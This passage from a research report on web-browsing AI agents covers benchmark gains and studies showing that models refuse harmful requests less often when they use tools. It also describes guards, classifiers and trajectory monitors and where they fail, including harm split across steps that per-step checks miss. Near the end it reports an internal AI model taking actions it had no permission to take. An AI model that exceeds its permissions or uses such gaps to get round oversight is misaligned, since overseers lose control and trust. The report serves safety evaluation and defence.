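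| Questions | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia topics | 2.15 | 2.95 |
| Open web, first agent | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Open web, second agent | 3.30 | 3.68 |

All three gains were statistically significant, but the study's main concern was that retrieval also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The Wikipedia gain of 0.80 is at least twice either web gain, but the model started from a lower score on those questions, so this doesn't show that Wikipedia is a better source than the open web. Larger models store more facts, so they would probably gain less on well-known topics.

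An agent can also use the web to check its answer. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on BrowseComp, a set of questions with short answers that are hard to find. They had the model check whether every condition in the question was satisfied before it answered. In their best set-up, this raised the score from 67.1% to 72.9%. On the paper's own question set, which is harder, the score rose from 12.4% to 16.8%.

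The charity's question requires synthesis, which means combining facts from several sources, because no single page compares the three grants. Synthesis is also the hardest gain to measure, because a long report has no single correct answer. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) analysed about 1,000 generated reports and identified 14 kinds of failure, grouped under reasoning, retrieval and generation, so an agent can find the right pages and still write a bad report.

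### How well agents do on browsing tests

BrowseComp scores rose from 30% to over 90% in about ten months, according to Zhao and colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they fit the wider trend. Scores this high leave little room to distinguish the best models.

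To make LoHoSearch harder, Zhao and colleagues mapped the links between about 7.6 million Wikipedia entries and used a program to choose obscure subjects and clues that many candidates would fit. The best model they tested, GPT-5.5, got 34.7% of the 544 questions right, and no other model got more than 16%. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly, it needed an average of 61 tool calls, compared with 35 on BrowseComp.

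The researchers threw out questions that an earlier DeepSeek model could answer repeatedly, which partly explains the low scores, so the 34.7% does not show how often a good agent gets an ordinary question right. They also ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, its default setting. For 29.2% of the questions, human reviewers could not completely rule out another correct answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 came out after the test.

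Agents have also struggled with vague requests. Needle in the Web tests whether a system can find a page that contains three loosely worded statements, as when someone half remembers an article about scientists recovering proteins from some ancient material. The six systems that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 scored between 12% and 33%. The hard questions used details far from the article's main subject, and GPT-4o's score fell from 59% on the easy questions to 12% on these. Human experts, given 15 minutes for each of 84 sampled questions, evidently coped much better, finding 86% of the easy pages and 79% of the hard ones. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were already old or small by the standards of late 2025, so these results cannot show how the systems of October 2026 would do.

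A more elaborate research product isn't always better. FutureSearch compared 11 commercial tools in 2025 and found that ChatGPT with the o3 model and ordinary web search beat OpenAI's own Deep Research, which took much longer. FutureSearch thought o3 might have done better because it double-checks its findings. Gemini's Deep Research, however, clearly beat Gemini with ordinary search. Small differences in the results mean little, because FutureSearch ran each of the 66 tasks only once per tool and the live web kept changing.

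The surrounding program also mattered in that comparison. ChatGPT's web version did better with o3 than FutureSearch's own ReAct loop did, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in the ReAct loop than in its own web version, possibly because of the trouble with PDFs.

### How errors enter and spread

It is tempting to treat a long run as a chain that breaks at its first mistake. If a model handled 95% of its tool calls correctly and any error ruined the run, it would complete only

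$$0.95^{35} \approx 17\%$$

of runs with 35 calls, the average for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's correct answers on BrowseComp. Yet that model scored 59% on BrowseComp even in its simplest set-up. Unless it makes very few mistakes, it must recover from many of them. A bad query often costs just one extra search. The mistakes that matter most are those that the agent records as facts or uses to decide where to look next.

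Weak sources can cause such mistakes. FutureSearch found that models often relied too readily on unreliable information and tended to stop at the first apparent solution. In the heating example, an agent that did both would open the installer's site, note 6,000 and move on to the report. A second source helps only if it is independent. Ten installers may all have copied the same old figure, and an agent that counted them separately would become more confident without having better evidence.

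Stale pages are harder to spot because they were once accurate. The installer's page described the 2025 grant correctly, and the closed Belmark scheme may still have an official page that looks current. An agent needs to check when each statement was true as well as who made it. Tests can also go out of date. Yao and colleagues found HotpotQA questions whose official answers may have been outdated, so an agent that found the current fact could lose a mark. FutureSearch avoided this in its main benchmark by giving agents a frozen copy of the web. This makes runs repeatable, but the benchmark cannot test how an agent copes when a page changes.

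A wrong early plan can do the most damage, because it determines which pages the agent ever sees. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 300 problems from each of several benchmarks and classified each failed run by the earliest error the agent could not recover from. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures began in the exploration stage, before the agent had found a reliable direction. On GAIA, the assistant tasks Starace used, about 6% did, and more failures came later, when the agent put its evidence together. Early planning therefore matters most when a question allows many plausible starting points.

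In successful BrowseComp runs, agents tended both to search for specific candidates instead of general keywords and to switch candidates when the evidence was weak. Runs with a lot of one habit and little of the other succeeded only about a quarter of the time. An agent that never switches can keep collecting material about the wrong candidate, which makes that candidate look better supported with each new page.

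To counter this, Zhou and colleagues had a program propose up to five directions, explore each one separately within a limited budget and compare the evidence before choosing. This resembles one level of a tree search whose branches contain web pages as well as the model's own ideas. On a small subset of BrowseComp, the method raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7% to 60.0%.

Most of that gain probably came from making several attempts. Five ordinary runs, with the program picking the answer the model was most confident about, scored 58.3%. All the reported scores on this subset are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that it had 60 questions and that the remaining difference was one question. With another model, Kimi-K25, the method used fewer tool calls, about 133 per question compared with about 205 for five independent runs. On ResearchRubrics, another deep-research benchmark, it improved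 on a single run by only 0.9 to 4.9 points.

An agent that has nearly filled its context can do better by starting over than by continuing from a summary. Zhao and colleagues tested both approaches with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on BrowseComp. The model scored 67.1% when they discarded everything except the original question, and 63.9% when it summarised its work and continued. One likely explanation is that a summary keeps earlier mistakes along with the useful facts.

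Trying a question several times helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer. With 16 tries per LoHoSearch question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the correct answer at least once for 38.3% of questions, up from 9.3% with a single try. Choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence gave the correct one for only 24.6%. This still beat a majority vote, so the models' confidence was useful for ranking answers, but it was a poor guide to how likely an answer was to be right. GPT-5.5 had a calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, of 48%.

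A confident wrong answer is worse for the charity than a gap in the table, because with a gap the charity can see where to look. On tasks that required a specific number, FutureSearch informally estimated that 70–80% of failures were incorrect assertions rather than refusals to answer.

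## Whether refusals hold when the model uses tools

Web access also helps people with harmful goals, unless the model refuses to use it for them. Testers can check whether refusal training carries over from chat to tool use by giving a model the same harmful requests with and without tools and comparing how often it refuses. Three studies that did this, or something close to it, found that every model refused less often with tools. The drop ranged from about 2 percentage points for a strong model in 2026 to about 40 for a small one. The testers made these requests directly, without trying to trick the model.

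### How far refusals fall

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires an agent to make several tool calls, usually in a particular order. The tools are synthetic, so searches return prepared results and no emails are sent. A program scores each required step, using a language model only for narrow checks, such as whether a message is on topic. A separate language-model judge determines whether the agent refused.

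The researchers rewrote some of the tasks as similar requests that a model could answer in one chat reply.

| Model | Refused as an agent | Refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

All four models refused more often in chat than when using tools, but the comparison was small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/44, which suggests that the comparison used 44 tasks, although the paper gives the number as 76. If there were 44, the gap for each Claude model is three tasks. The wording also had to change between the two settings, because asking an agent to do something isn't the same as asking a chatbot to write about it, so tools may not explain the whole gap.

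When these agents didn't refuse, they were quite capable of completing the tasks. On the benchmark's full public set, GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and earned 90.1% of the marks on the rest, about the same as on harmless versions of the tasks (89.9%). The tasks were fairly easy, so this is weak evidence about harder ones. Refusal rates depended much more on the model than on whether it was used as a chatbot or an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of the public tasks and Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1%. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test on mock websites, in which GPT-4o attempted or completed 68.7% of harmful tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36.0%. These figures cover only agents, so they can't show what the tools changed.

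Those models date from 2024. The best evidence on newer ones is *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), although its tools work on images and do not search the web. The researchers took nearly 8,000 harmful questions, each with a picture, from three public test sets. They gave these to eleven models, first without tools and then in a ReAct loop, in which the models could zoom in, label objects, read text in the picture and run code. They measured the refusal failure rate, the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't decline, and counted a reply as safe if it recognised the risk and gave a suitable warning.

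| Model | Failures without tools | Failures with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |
| Average of all 11 models | 32.3% | 38.0% |

With tools, the failure rate rose for every model on every test set, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 68.7%, is the relative rise for GLM-5V-Turbo on one of the three sets. Here too, the choice of model mattered more than the tools. GPT-5.4 with tools failed less often than nine of the other ten models did without them.

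There were also many changes in both directions that the averages don't show. With tools, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped refusing 545 requests that it had refused without them, but it also refused 214 that it had answered without them. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the commercial models ran with their default settings, which allow answers to vary between runs.

Google offers a version of Gemini 3 Flash with built-in image tools. Its failure rate was 48.2%, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version, so the effect isn't limited to the researchers' scaffold. However, the researchers couldn't control or inspect Google's tools, and other differences between the two versions may have contributed to this unusually large gap.

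### Refusals with Wikipedia and the open web

Yu and colleagues, whose study found that retrieval improved a small model's answers, also measured what it did to refusals. They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion weights, along with GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered harmful requests without retrieval, as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and as two different agents that could search the web. These are the refusal rates on one of their two sets of harmful requests:

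| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web, first agent | Open web, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 62% | 72% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 61% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 57% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 47% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 63% | 57% |
| Average | 84% | 63% | 60% | 61% |

On the other set, the average fell from 97% to between 78% and 83%. Chance could not explain the overall pattern, but it could explain a single result, such as GPT-4o-mini's drop from 75% to 68%, because the margins of error in this table are up to 12 points.

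Nearly all of the drop in refusals of harmful requests came when the model gained access to Wikipedia, and the open web added little, although the researchers describe a steady decline as access broadens. Similarly, in a follow-up with Llama 3.2, retrieving one document from one search lowered refusals noticeably, and retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds lowered them only slightly more.

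The paper also claims that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which are versions with their refusal behaviour removed. Some agents did refuse less often than the uncensored version of the same model on the study's two tests of social bias, but none did on its two sets of harmful requests.

Retrieval didn't make the model's answers less safe on every kind of prompt. On 250 harmless prompts, Llama 3.2 scored 4.39 out of 5 for safety without retrieval and 4.45 with it, a difference well within chance.

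This experiment cannot show what caused the drop in refusals. Each agent had its own instructions, decided whether to search, and chose which pages to read. The instructions, the searching, or the text of the pages could each have made the model less likely to refuse.

### The page matters more than the tool

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated these possibilities by choosing the page in advance. They collected 1,405 real web pages on the topics of 320 harmful requests, then gave the same page to a model in different ways. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and its scores agreed well with human raters' scores. The table shows average scores for eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

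| Set-up | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Researchers paste the page into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Model gets the request and the address together, then fetches the page | 2.66 |
| Model fetches the page first, then gets the request | 2.44 |
| Model gets the request and fetches an unrelated page | 1.72 |

Pasting in a relevant page raised the score by 0.67, and having the model fetch it added another 0.19, so the text of the page accounts for more than three quarters of the total rise of 0.86. The share of answers scoring 3 or more, which the researchers count as harmful, rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched one.

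Fetching had a smaller and less consistent effect. It was statistically significant in five of the eight models, and for the largest, Qwen2.5 32B, pasting the page in gave a slightly higher score than fetching it. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are also hard to interpret because, after fetching the page, it produced another tool call instead of an answer in 47% of cases, and the judge scored those calls along with the answers.

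When the model fetched the page before it knew about the harmful request, it scored about the same as with a pasted page, so using a tool did not in itself raise the score further. The score rose further only when the model used the tool in response to the harmful request, as if starting the task made it harder to decline. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias.

Fetching first also gives the model an extra turn, so the researchers checked whether any extra turn would help. In a test of six models with pages that supplied what the request asked for, fetching first lowered the score by 0.29, while a harmless greeting before the ordinary request lowered it by 0.10. Roughly a third of the benefit might therefore come from the extra turn, and the modest remainder from commitment. Within the Qwen family, this effect shrank with model size, from 0.41 points at 3 billion weights to 0.21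 at 32 billion.

These results apply when a model is given an address and told to read the page. When models could decide for themselves whether to fetch something for a harmful request, and so could refuse before reading any page, how often they tried varied greatly. The small Qwen2.5 3B tried for 85.1% of requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and OpenAI's o4-mini for 1.4%.

### Pages that warn against the act

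A web page that opposes a harmful act can still make a model less cautious about helping with it. Nawal and colleagues rated each page's stance from 1, for pages that oppose the act, to 5, for pages that supply exactly what the request asks for. When the model fetched a page that opposed the act, its responses scored 2.25 on average, compared with 1.80 with no page, where a higher score means a less cautious response. In one case, an article debunking a false claim led Llama 3.1 8B to write disinformation that it had refused to write without the article.

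The paper presents this as a 25% increase in harmful compliance, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If a full refusal scored 0 instead of 1, the same answers would average 0.80 and 1.25, an increase of 56%. The change is better described as a rise of 0.45 points on a five-point scale.

Even 0.45 may overstate the rise. For all four Qwen models, the differences in the paper's main table fall outside its confidence intervals for this effect, whose midpoints are about a third of a point lower. The midpoints for all eight models average a rise of 0.26. The effect is still reliably above zero in five models, but not in Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 32B.

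The researchers summarise their results in a formula for the rise in harmfulness over the score with no page:

$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma \tilde{s}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the effect of having any relevant page, and $\beta$ is the extra effect when the model fetches it in response to the request ($B = 1$) instead of receiving it some other way ($B = 0$). The stance $\tilde{s}$ runs from 0 for a page that opposes the act to 1 for one that supplies the requested content, and $\gamma$ is the effect of moving from 0 to 1. Fetched pages scored 2.25 at $\tilde{s} = 0$ and 2.91 at $\tilde{s} = 1$, so $\gamma = 0.66$. Comparing fetching after the request with fetching before it gives $\beta = 0.22$. If that effect is the same for warnings as for other pages, $\alpha$ is about 0.45 − 0.22 = 0.23.

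The formula assumes that the score rises in a straight line as pages become more helpful to the harmful request, but the actual scores did not. Pages that discussed the topic without supplying anything, one step up from outright opposition, should have scored about 2.42. They scored 2.73, slightly more than pages that supplied part or most of what the request asked for (both 2.71). Most of the effect came from pages being about the topic, and useful content added surprisingly little. Because each stance level needed different pages, their length or apparent authority may also have affected the scores.

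The harmful details probably came from the model's own knowledge. In two Qwen models, 88–90% of the three-word sequences in the affected answers did not appear on the page. The researchers then measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with a refusal, using 50 requests per model chosen because they had shown the effect.

| Text the model had fetched | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
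| None | 83% | 92% |
| Page with warnings | 18% | 30% |
| Same page with the topic's key words replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated article of similar length | 77% | 79% |

Replacing the key words brought back most of the refusals, even though the warnings were still there. A plausible explanation is that the topic's vocabulary prompts the model to draw on what it already knows about the subject. The requests chosen had already shown the effect, so the results overstate its average strength, but the contrast between the original and edited pages is still informative.

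The researchers repeated two of the comparisons on models that they reached through companies' online services. The table shows changes in mean harmfulness.

| Model | Fetching after the request, compared with before it | Warning page, compared with no page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (timing), 3.5 Sonnet (warnings) | +0.26 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.37 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.08 | +0.39 |
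| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.31 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| o4-mini | +0.04 | +0.07 |

GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude refused nearly everything with or without a warning page. The timing of the fetch mattered more for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose share of answers scoring 3 or more was 11.7% when it fetched the page after the request and 4.3% when it fetched it before. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, was safer when it fetched the page in response to the request.

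The column on warning pages leaves out requests for copyrighted material. In that category, the warning page lowered the score by 1.75 to 3.38 points in four of the six models. These drops were far larger than any increase elsewhere. The researchers argue that such pages aren't really on topic because they discuss copyright enforcement, not the work the user wants. That may be right, but the averages for the open-weight models include copyright requests, and leaving them out here makes the finding look more uniform than it was.

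### Competing explanations

Takehi and colleagues suspect that as tool results pile up, the original request becomes a smaller part of what the model reads, and its harmful purpose stands out less. As evidence, they report that on requests a model had refused without tools, it failed more often in runs with more tool calls. When it made no calls, its failure rate was close to zero.

Another possible explanation for this pattern is that willingness to comply leads to tool calls, rather than the reverse. A model that recognises a harmful request straight away has no reason to call a tool, while one that has missed the harm or decided to help will carry on.

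The unrelated pages in the study by Nawal and colleagues are a better test of dilution, because an irrelevant page dilutes a request as much as a relevant one of the same length. With unrelated pages, the average score was slightly lower than with no page. Diluting the request with a single page therefore seems to do little harm by itself, at least in these small models. Neither study isolates how the text accumulated over dozens of tool calls affects refusals, so it is unclear whether this holds in longer runs.

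The two studies seem to disagree about whether a tool's output matters. Takehi and colleagues gave models a zoom tool and compared it with a dummy version that always returned the original picture. The failure rate was 34.0% with the working tool and 34.2% with the dummy. They concluded that calling the tool matters more than its output. In the web experiment, however, an irrelevant page removed the effect altogether.

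But the original picture was just as relevant to the request as an enlarged part. The zoom experiment changed how much detail the model received but not the topic, while the web experiment changed the topic. Both results can be true if a model becomes less likely to refuse when it receives more material on the harmful topic, even if that material adds nothing new. A dummy tool that returned an unrelated picture would show whether the topic matters for images too.

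Yu and colleagues suggest that an agent's instructions to search and answer may crowd out its safety training. The web experiment gives this little support. Most of the rise in harmfulness appeared when models were given a pasted page and no instructions about tools. Models that fetched the page before seeing the request had the same tool instructions as those that fetched it afterwards, but their harmfulness scores were no higher than with a pasted page.

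Takehi and colleagues also propose that tools shift a model's focus from safety to describing what it has found. They looked at requests that a model refused both with and without tools. With tools, 52.3% of the refusals opened by describing the picture, compared with about 19% without them. The shift in focus is real, but the comparison doesn't show that it causes failures, because the model still refused all of these requests.

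Relevance is the best-supported explanation for why refusals fall in small open-weight models. Commitment appears to have a smaller effect, and there is little sign of dilution over short runs. The cause is much less clear in the strongest models of 2026, because the experiments that separate these explanations used older or smaller models.

### When reasoning raises refusals

More steps don't always mean fewer refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues added different instructions to the same tool-using agents and recorded how often they refused:

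| Added instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 85.2% | 1.1% |
| Think step by step | 47.7% | 87.1% | 3.8% |
| Explain planned tool calls before acting (ReAct) | 61.7% | 93.2% | 10.6% |
| Refuse malicious or illegal requests | 82.6% | 95.1% | 32.7% |

The ReAct instruction raised refusals in all three models by 8 to 13 points, probably because it made them write out a harmful plan before starting the task. A general instruction to think step by step had little effect, so the content of the reasoning probably matters more than the amount.

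The agents had tools in every row of the table, so it compares ways of using tools rather than tool use with chat, and it doesn't contradict the finding that tools lower refusals. Takehi and colleagues tested the effects of both tools and prompt structure on five commercial models. Adding tools raised the failure rate from 22.0% to 25.8% with a minimal prompt, and from 22.1% to 26.3% with a structured prompt for step-by-step work. The structure made almost no difference, which fits Gringras's finding, cited by Starace, that scaffolds alone changed measured safety only slightly.

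It is less clear why the structured prompt didn't raise refusals as the ReAct instruction had two years earlier. One difference is that it told models to first describe the picture in detail, which doesn't make them spell out what the user wants to do. Newer models may also reason about a request without being told to, so the instruction would add less.

### Remedies that testers have tried

The simplest remedy is to remind the model to refuse. In the table above, one extra instruction raised GPT-4o's refusal rate by 34 points, although Mistral Large 2 still went ahead with about two thirds of the harmful tasks. Yu and colleagues told their agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. Across all models and agents, these instructions recovered an average of about half of the refusals lost to retrieval on one set of harmful requests and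 just over a third on the other. In a few cases, such as Llama 3.2 with one of the web agents, refusals returned to their original level.

Repeating the user's request also helps. After an agent had used tools to answer, Takehi and colleagues discarded the answer, showed the model the original question and picture again, and asked for a new answer with the tools switched off. They added no mention of safety. Failures fell in all the models, by an average of 7.6%. This could be a relative fall, equal to about 3 percentage points or half of the increase caused by the tools, or a fall of 7.6 percentage points, which would more than cancel that increase.

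The researchers see this as evidence for diluted context, because the procedure repeats the harmful request to the model. But it also gives the model a second chance to refuse and takes away its tools, and either change could help. Asking for a second answer without repeating the request would show how much the repetition contributes. The cause may not matter much to a developer who only wants fewer failures, and the procedure adds one model call per task.

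Fetching a page before the model receives the request reduces commitment, and in tests by Nawal and colleagues it also improved ordinary answers. On 94 trivia questions per model, accuracy averaged 85.0% when the model fetched the page first and 68.5% when it received the question and the address together. This arrangement suits products in which the user supplies a link or a document. It's much harder to use in a deep research agent, which needs the user's request to choose pages.

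Shortening the page is less effective. In six of the open-weight models, fetching a page raised harmfulness by 0.92 points, and replacing the page with a neutral 400-word summary reduced the rise to 0.58. When the model received only the passages that best matched the request, the rise was 0.88. Both methods keep the text most relevant to the request, which also makes the model less likely to refuse. Removing that text would defeat the purpose of the search, so a developer can't solve the problem just by filtering out irrelevant text.

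All these remedies leave the trained model unchanged. Takehi and colleagues argue that developers should also train and test refusals with tools switched on, instead of assuming that safe behaviour in chat will carry over. Their results show that testing without tools isn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate of the 11 models without tools, but GPT-5.4's was lower with them.

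## What filters, monitoring and knowledge removal can catch

When a model with tools fails to refuse a harmful request, other safeguards may still block it. Filters and monitors can check an agent's plans, searches and drafts as well as the user's request, so they have more chances than in a chat to detect harm, but also more chances to interrupt harmless work. They may still miss harm that isn't visible in any single piece of text. An agent can get around knowledge removal by looking up facts that its model lacks.

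### From single messages to whole runs

The developer of a classifier sets a threshold, the score at which the system blocks a text. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the system blocks, and precision is the share of blocked texts that are harmful. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes safeguards for an agent that could research the web, operate a browser and run code. Two classifiers check the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the final output for biological risks. A fast classifier determines whether a text is about biology and, if it is, passes it to a slower reasoning model. The slower model sorts the text into one of three categories: weapons work with no likely legitimate use, high-risk "dual-use" research that could serve good or bad ends, and general scientific explanation. The category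 determines whether the user may see the text.

| Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Separate biology from other topics | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Separate dangerous biology from the rest, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Mistakenly flagging a cookery question as biology does little harm, because a second model checks it. The second model's mistakes matter more. In the test it missed about one in six dangerous texts, and about a third of its flags were wrong. OpenAI deliberately made this test hard, partly by including examples that an earlier version had missed, so the model probably misses a smaller share of dangerous texts in normal use. But a larger share of its flags could be wrong, because dangerous requests are much rarer in normal use than in the test.

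Checking tool calls covers text that a chat filter would ignore, but each check may still apply to only one step. Suppose the garden volunteers have 1,000 to spend and let an agent order their supplies. A rule that blocks any order above 1,000 would allow twelve orders of 90 each, which together cost 1,080. Only a check that adds up the orders can detect the overspending.

Harm can also depend on how an agent's steps fit together. OpenAI argues in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that developers should ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed. A monitor needs the agent's trajectory to judge what outcome the actions are working toward.

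### Checks at four stages

A deep research agent produces intermediate outputs that can be checked before it finishes its report. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) put a separate language-model guard at each of four stages: the request, the plan, the retrieved pages and the report.

The guards for the request, plan and report each assign the text a category and a severity from 1 to 3. At severity 3, the guard blocks the text and normally ends the run, although a bad plan may instead go back for replanning. At 1 or 2, it rewrites the text and passes the new version on. The guards also look up similar past cases and become stricter if, for example, severity has risen from one stage to the next, so each check uses some information about the whole run.

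The guard for retrieved pages looks for malicious addresses and content, and scores each page from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. A malicious page gets the lowest score and a warning label, but it still goes to the part of the system that writes the report.

To test the guards, the researchers built DRSafeBench, a set of 828 research questions. They took harmful and harmless questions from five existing safety benchmarks and kept those that called for real research. They also added questions with garbled wording, broken formatting or demands too large to handle, so the results probably reflect how the system handles poor requests as well as harmful ones.

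| Model running the agent | Defence success without guards | With guards | Over-refusal without guards | With guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 54.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4% | 61.0% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.7% | 58.1% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| o4-mini | 32.4% | 53.7% | 13.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 57.4% | 15.7% | 6.2% |
| Average | 40.3% | 56.8% | 12.4% | 6.4% |

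The guards raised the average defence success rate by 16.5 percentage points, but the system still failed in about 43% of cases. Although the system had more checks, it refused fewer harmless requests with every model except GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the guards can repair a borderline request instead of rejecting it.

The guards' error rates differed greatly between stages. These are the ranges across the same five models:

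| Stage | Problems missed | Acceptable material flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 33–45% | 8–10% |
| Plan | 10–15% | 16–58% |
| Retrieved pages | 65–88% | Not reported |
| Report | 41–61% | 0–6% |

The plan looks like the best place to catch problems, but this guard also checks whether a plan divides the work sensibly. The published error rates imply that most plans in the test were flawed, so a guard that flagged nearly every plan would have missed few of the flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to this, flagging 58% of the acceptable plans.

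Page screening was by far the weakest stage. GPT-5 did best, catching 35% of bad pages on the more favourable of two measures, although the paper's text gives GPT-4o's 29% as the best result. Better screening would improve reports, but it might do little against misuse, because an up-to-date paper in a respected journal would score well for helpfulness, authority and timeliness even if the reader intended to misuse it.

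Four layers of checks sound safer than they turned out to be. With o4-mini, the four guards missed 36%, 10%, 88% and 61% of problems. If every problem appeared at all four stages and the guards made mistakes independently, only

$$0.36 \times 0.10 \times 0.88 \times 0.61 \approx 2\%$$

would get past them all. The complete system actually failed in 46% of cases. Some problems appear at only one stage, and similar guards probably overlook the same things, so a developer can't multiply the layers' error rates to estimate the safety of the whole.

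Huang and colleagues also added the guards to o4-mini one at a time. The request guard raised defence success by 12.7 points, the plan guard by another 3.4, the page guard by 1.7 and the report guard by 3.6. The order favours the request guard, because each later guard gets credit only for what the earlier ones missed. Still, checking the request takes little compute, and blocking it at that stage avoids all the later work.

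Using GPT-5 as the guard model, with o4-mini still running the agent, raised defence success from 53.7% to 62.5% and slightly reduced over-refusal. A company could therefore improve its protection without changing the agent, although a stronger guard may cost more to run.

### False alarms add up over long runs

A false-alarm rate that is negligible in a chat can be a serious problem for an agent. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless step with probability $p$, and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless run of $n$ steps at least once is

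$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| False-alarm rate per step | Harmless 40-step runs flagged | Harmless 200-step runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 18% |
| 0.05% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.005% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

At 0.1% per step, the filter would also interrupt about 24% of 275-call searches, the length of the Game of 24 search described earlier. The middle row uses the rate at which Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged real traffic, but it is only a rough guide because that traffic wasn't made up of agent steps. To flag no more than 1% of harmless 200-step runs, a filter could wrongly flag only about one step in 20,000.

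Most of the flagged runs would be harmless. Suppose that each run has 40 steps, one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 90% of harmful runs. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the filter would flag about 390 harmless runs in every 10,000 and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones. Reviewers would have to check an average of more than 400 flagged runs to find a harmful one.

In practice, mistakes at different steps won't be independent. An agent comparing heating grants may never set off a biology filter, while one helping to develop a vaccine may set it off repeatedly. If all the mistakes fell in the same few runs, a rate of 0.1% per step could affect as few as 0.1% of 40-step runs. But the same researchers, such as those developing vaccines, would then have nearly every long run interrupted.

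A system can reduce false alarms by acting only after two flags in a run. If each harmless step has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this rule would interrupt about 0.08% of harmless 40-step runs and 1.7% of harmless 200-step runs. It would help the vaccine researcher little, because her false alarms come in groups. She could benefit more from a second classifier that reviews each flag in context, or from a system that pauses a flagged run and saves the work instead of ending the run.

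Repeated checks also help catch real misuse. If each step of a harmful run had an independent 5% chance of triggering the filter, the filter would catch a 40-step run 87% of the time. This helps only if the individual steps look more suspicious than ordinary work. If they don't, more checks of the same kind mostly add false alarms, and the monitor has to assess the steps together.

### Monitoring the run and the account

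During limited use within the company, an internal OpenAI model that could work on its own for very long periods took actions it had no permission to take, which earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that examines the model's whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

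OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It published no detection rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

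This monitor is meant to stop a model from going beyond what its user wants. Misuse is harder to handle because the user may want the harmful result, so someone else has to decide whether a flagged run should continue. The guards built by Huang and colleagues have a similar limitation, since they rely on the user to confirm uncertain decisions. With hundreds of false alarms for each real case, having someone else review them could take a large staff.

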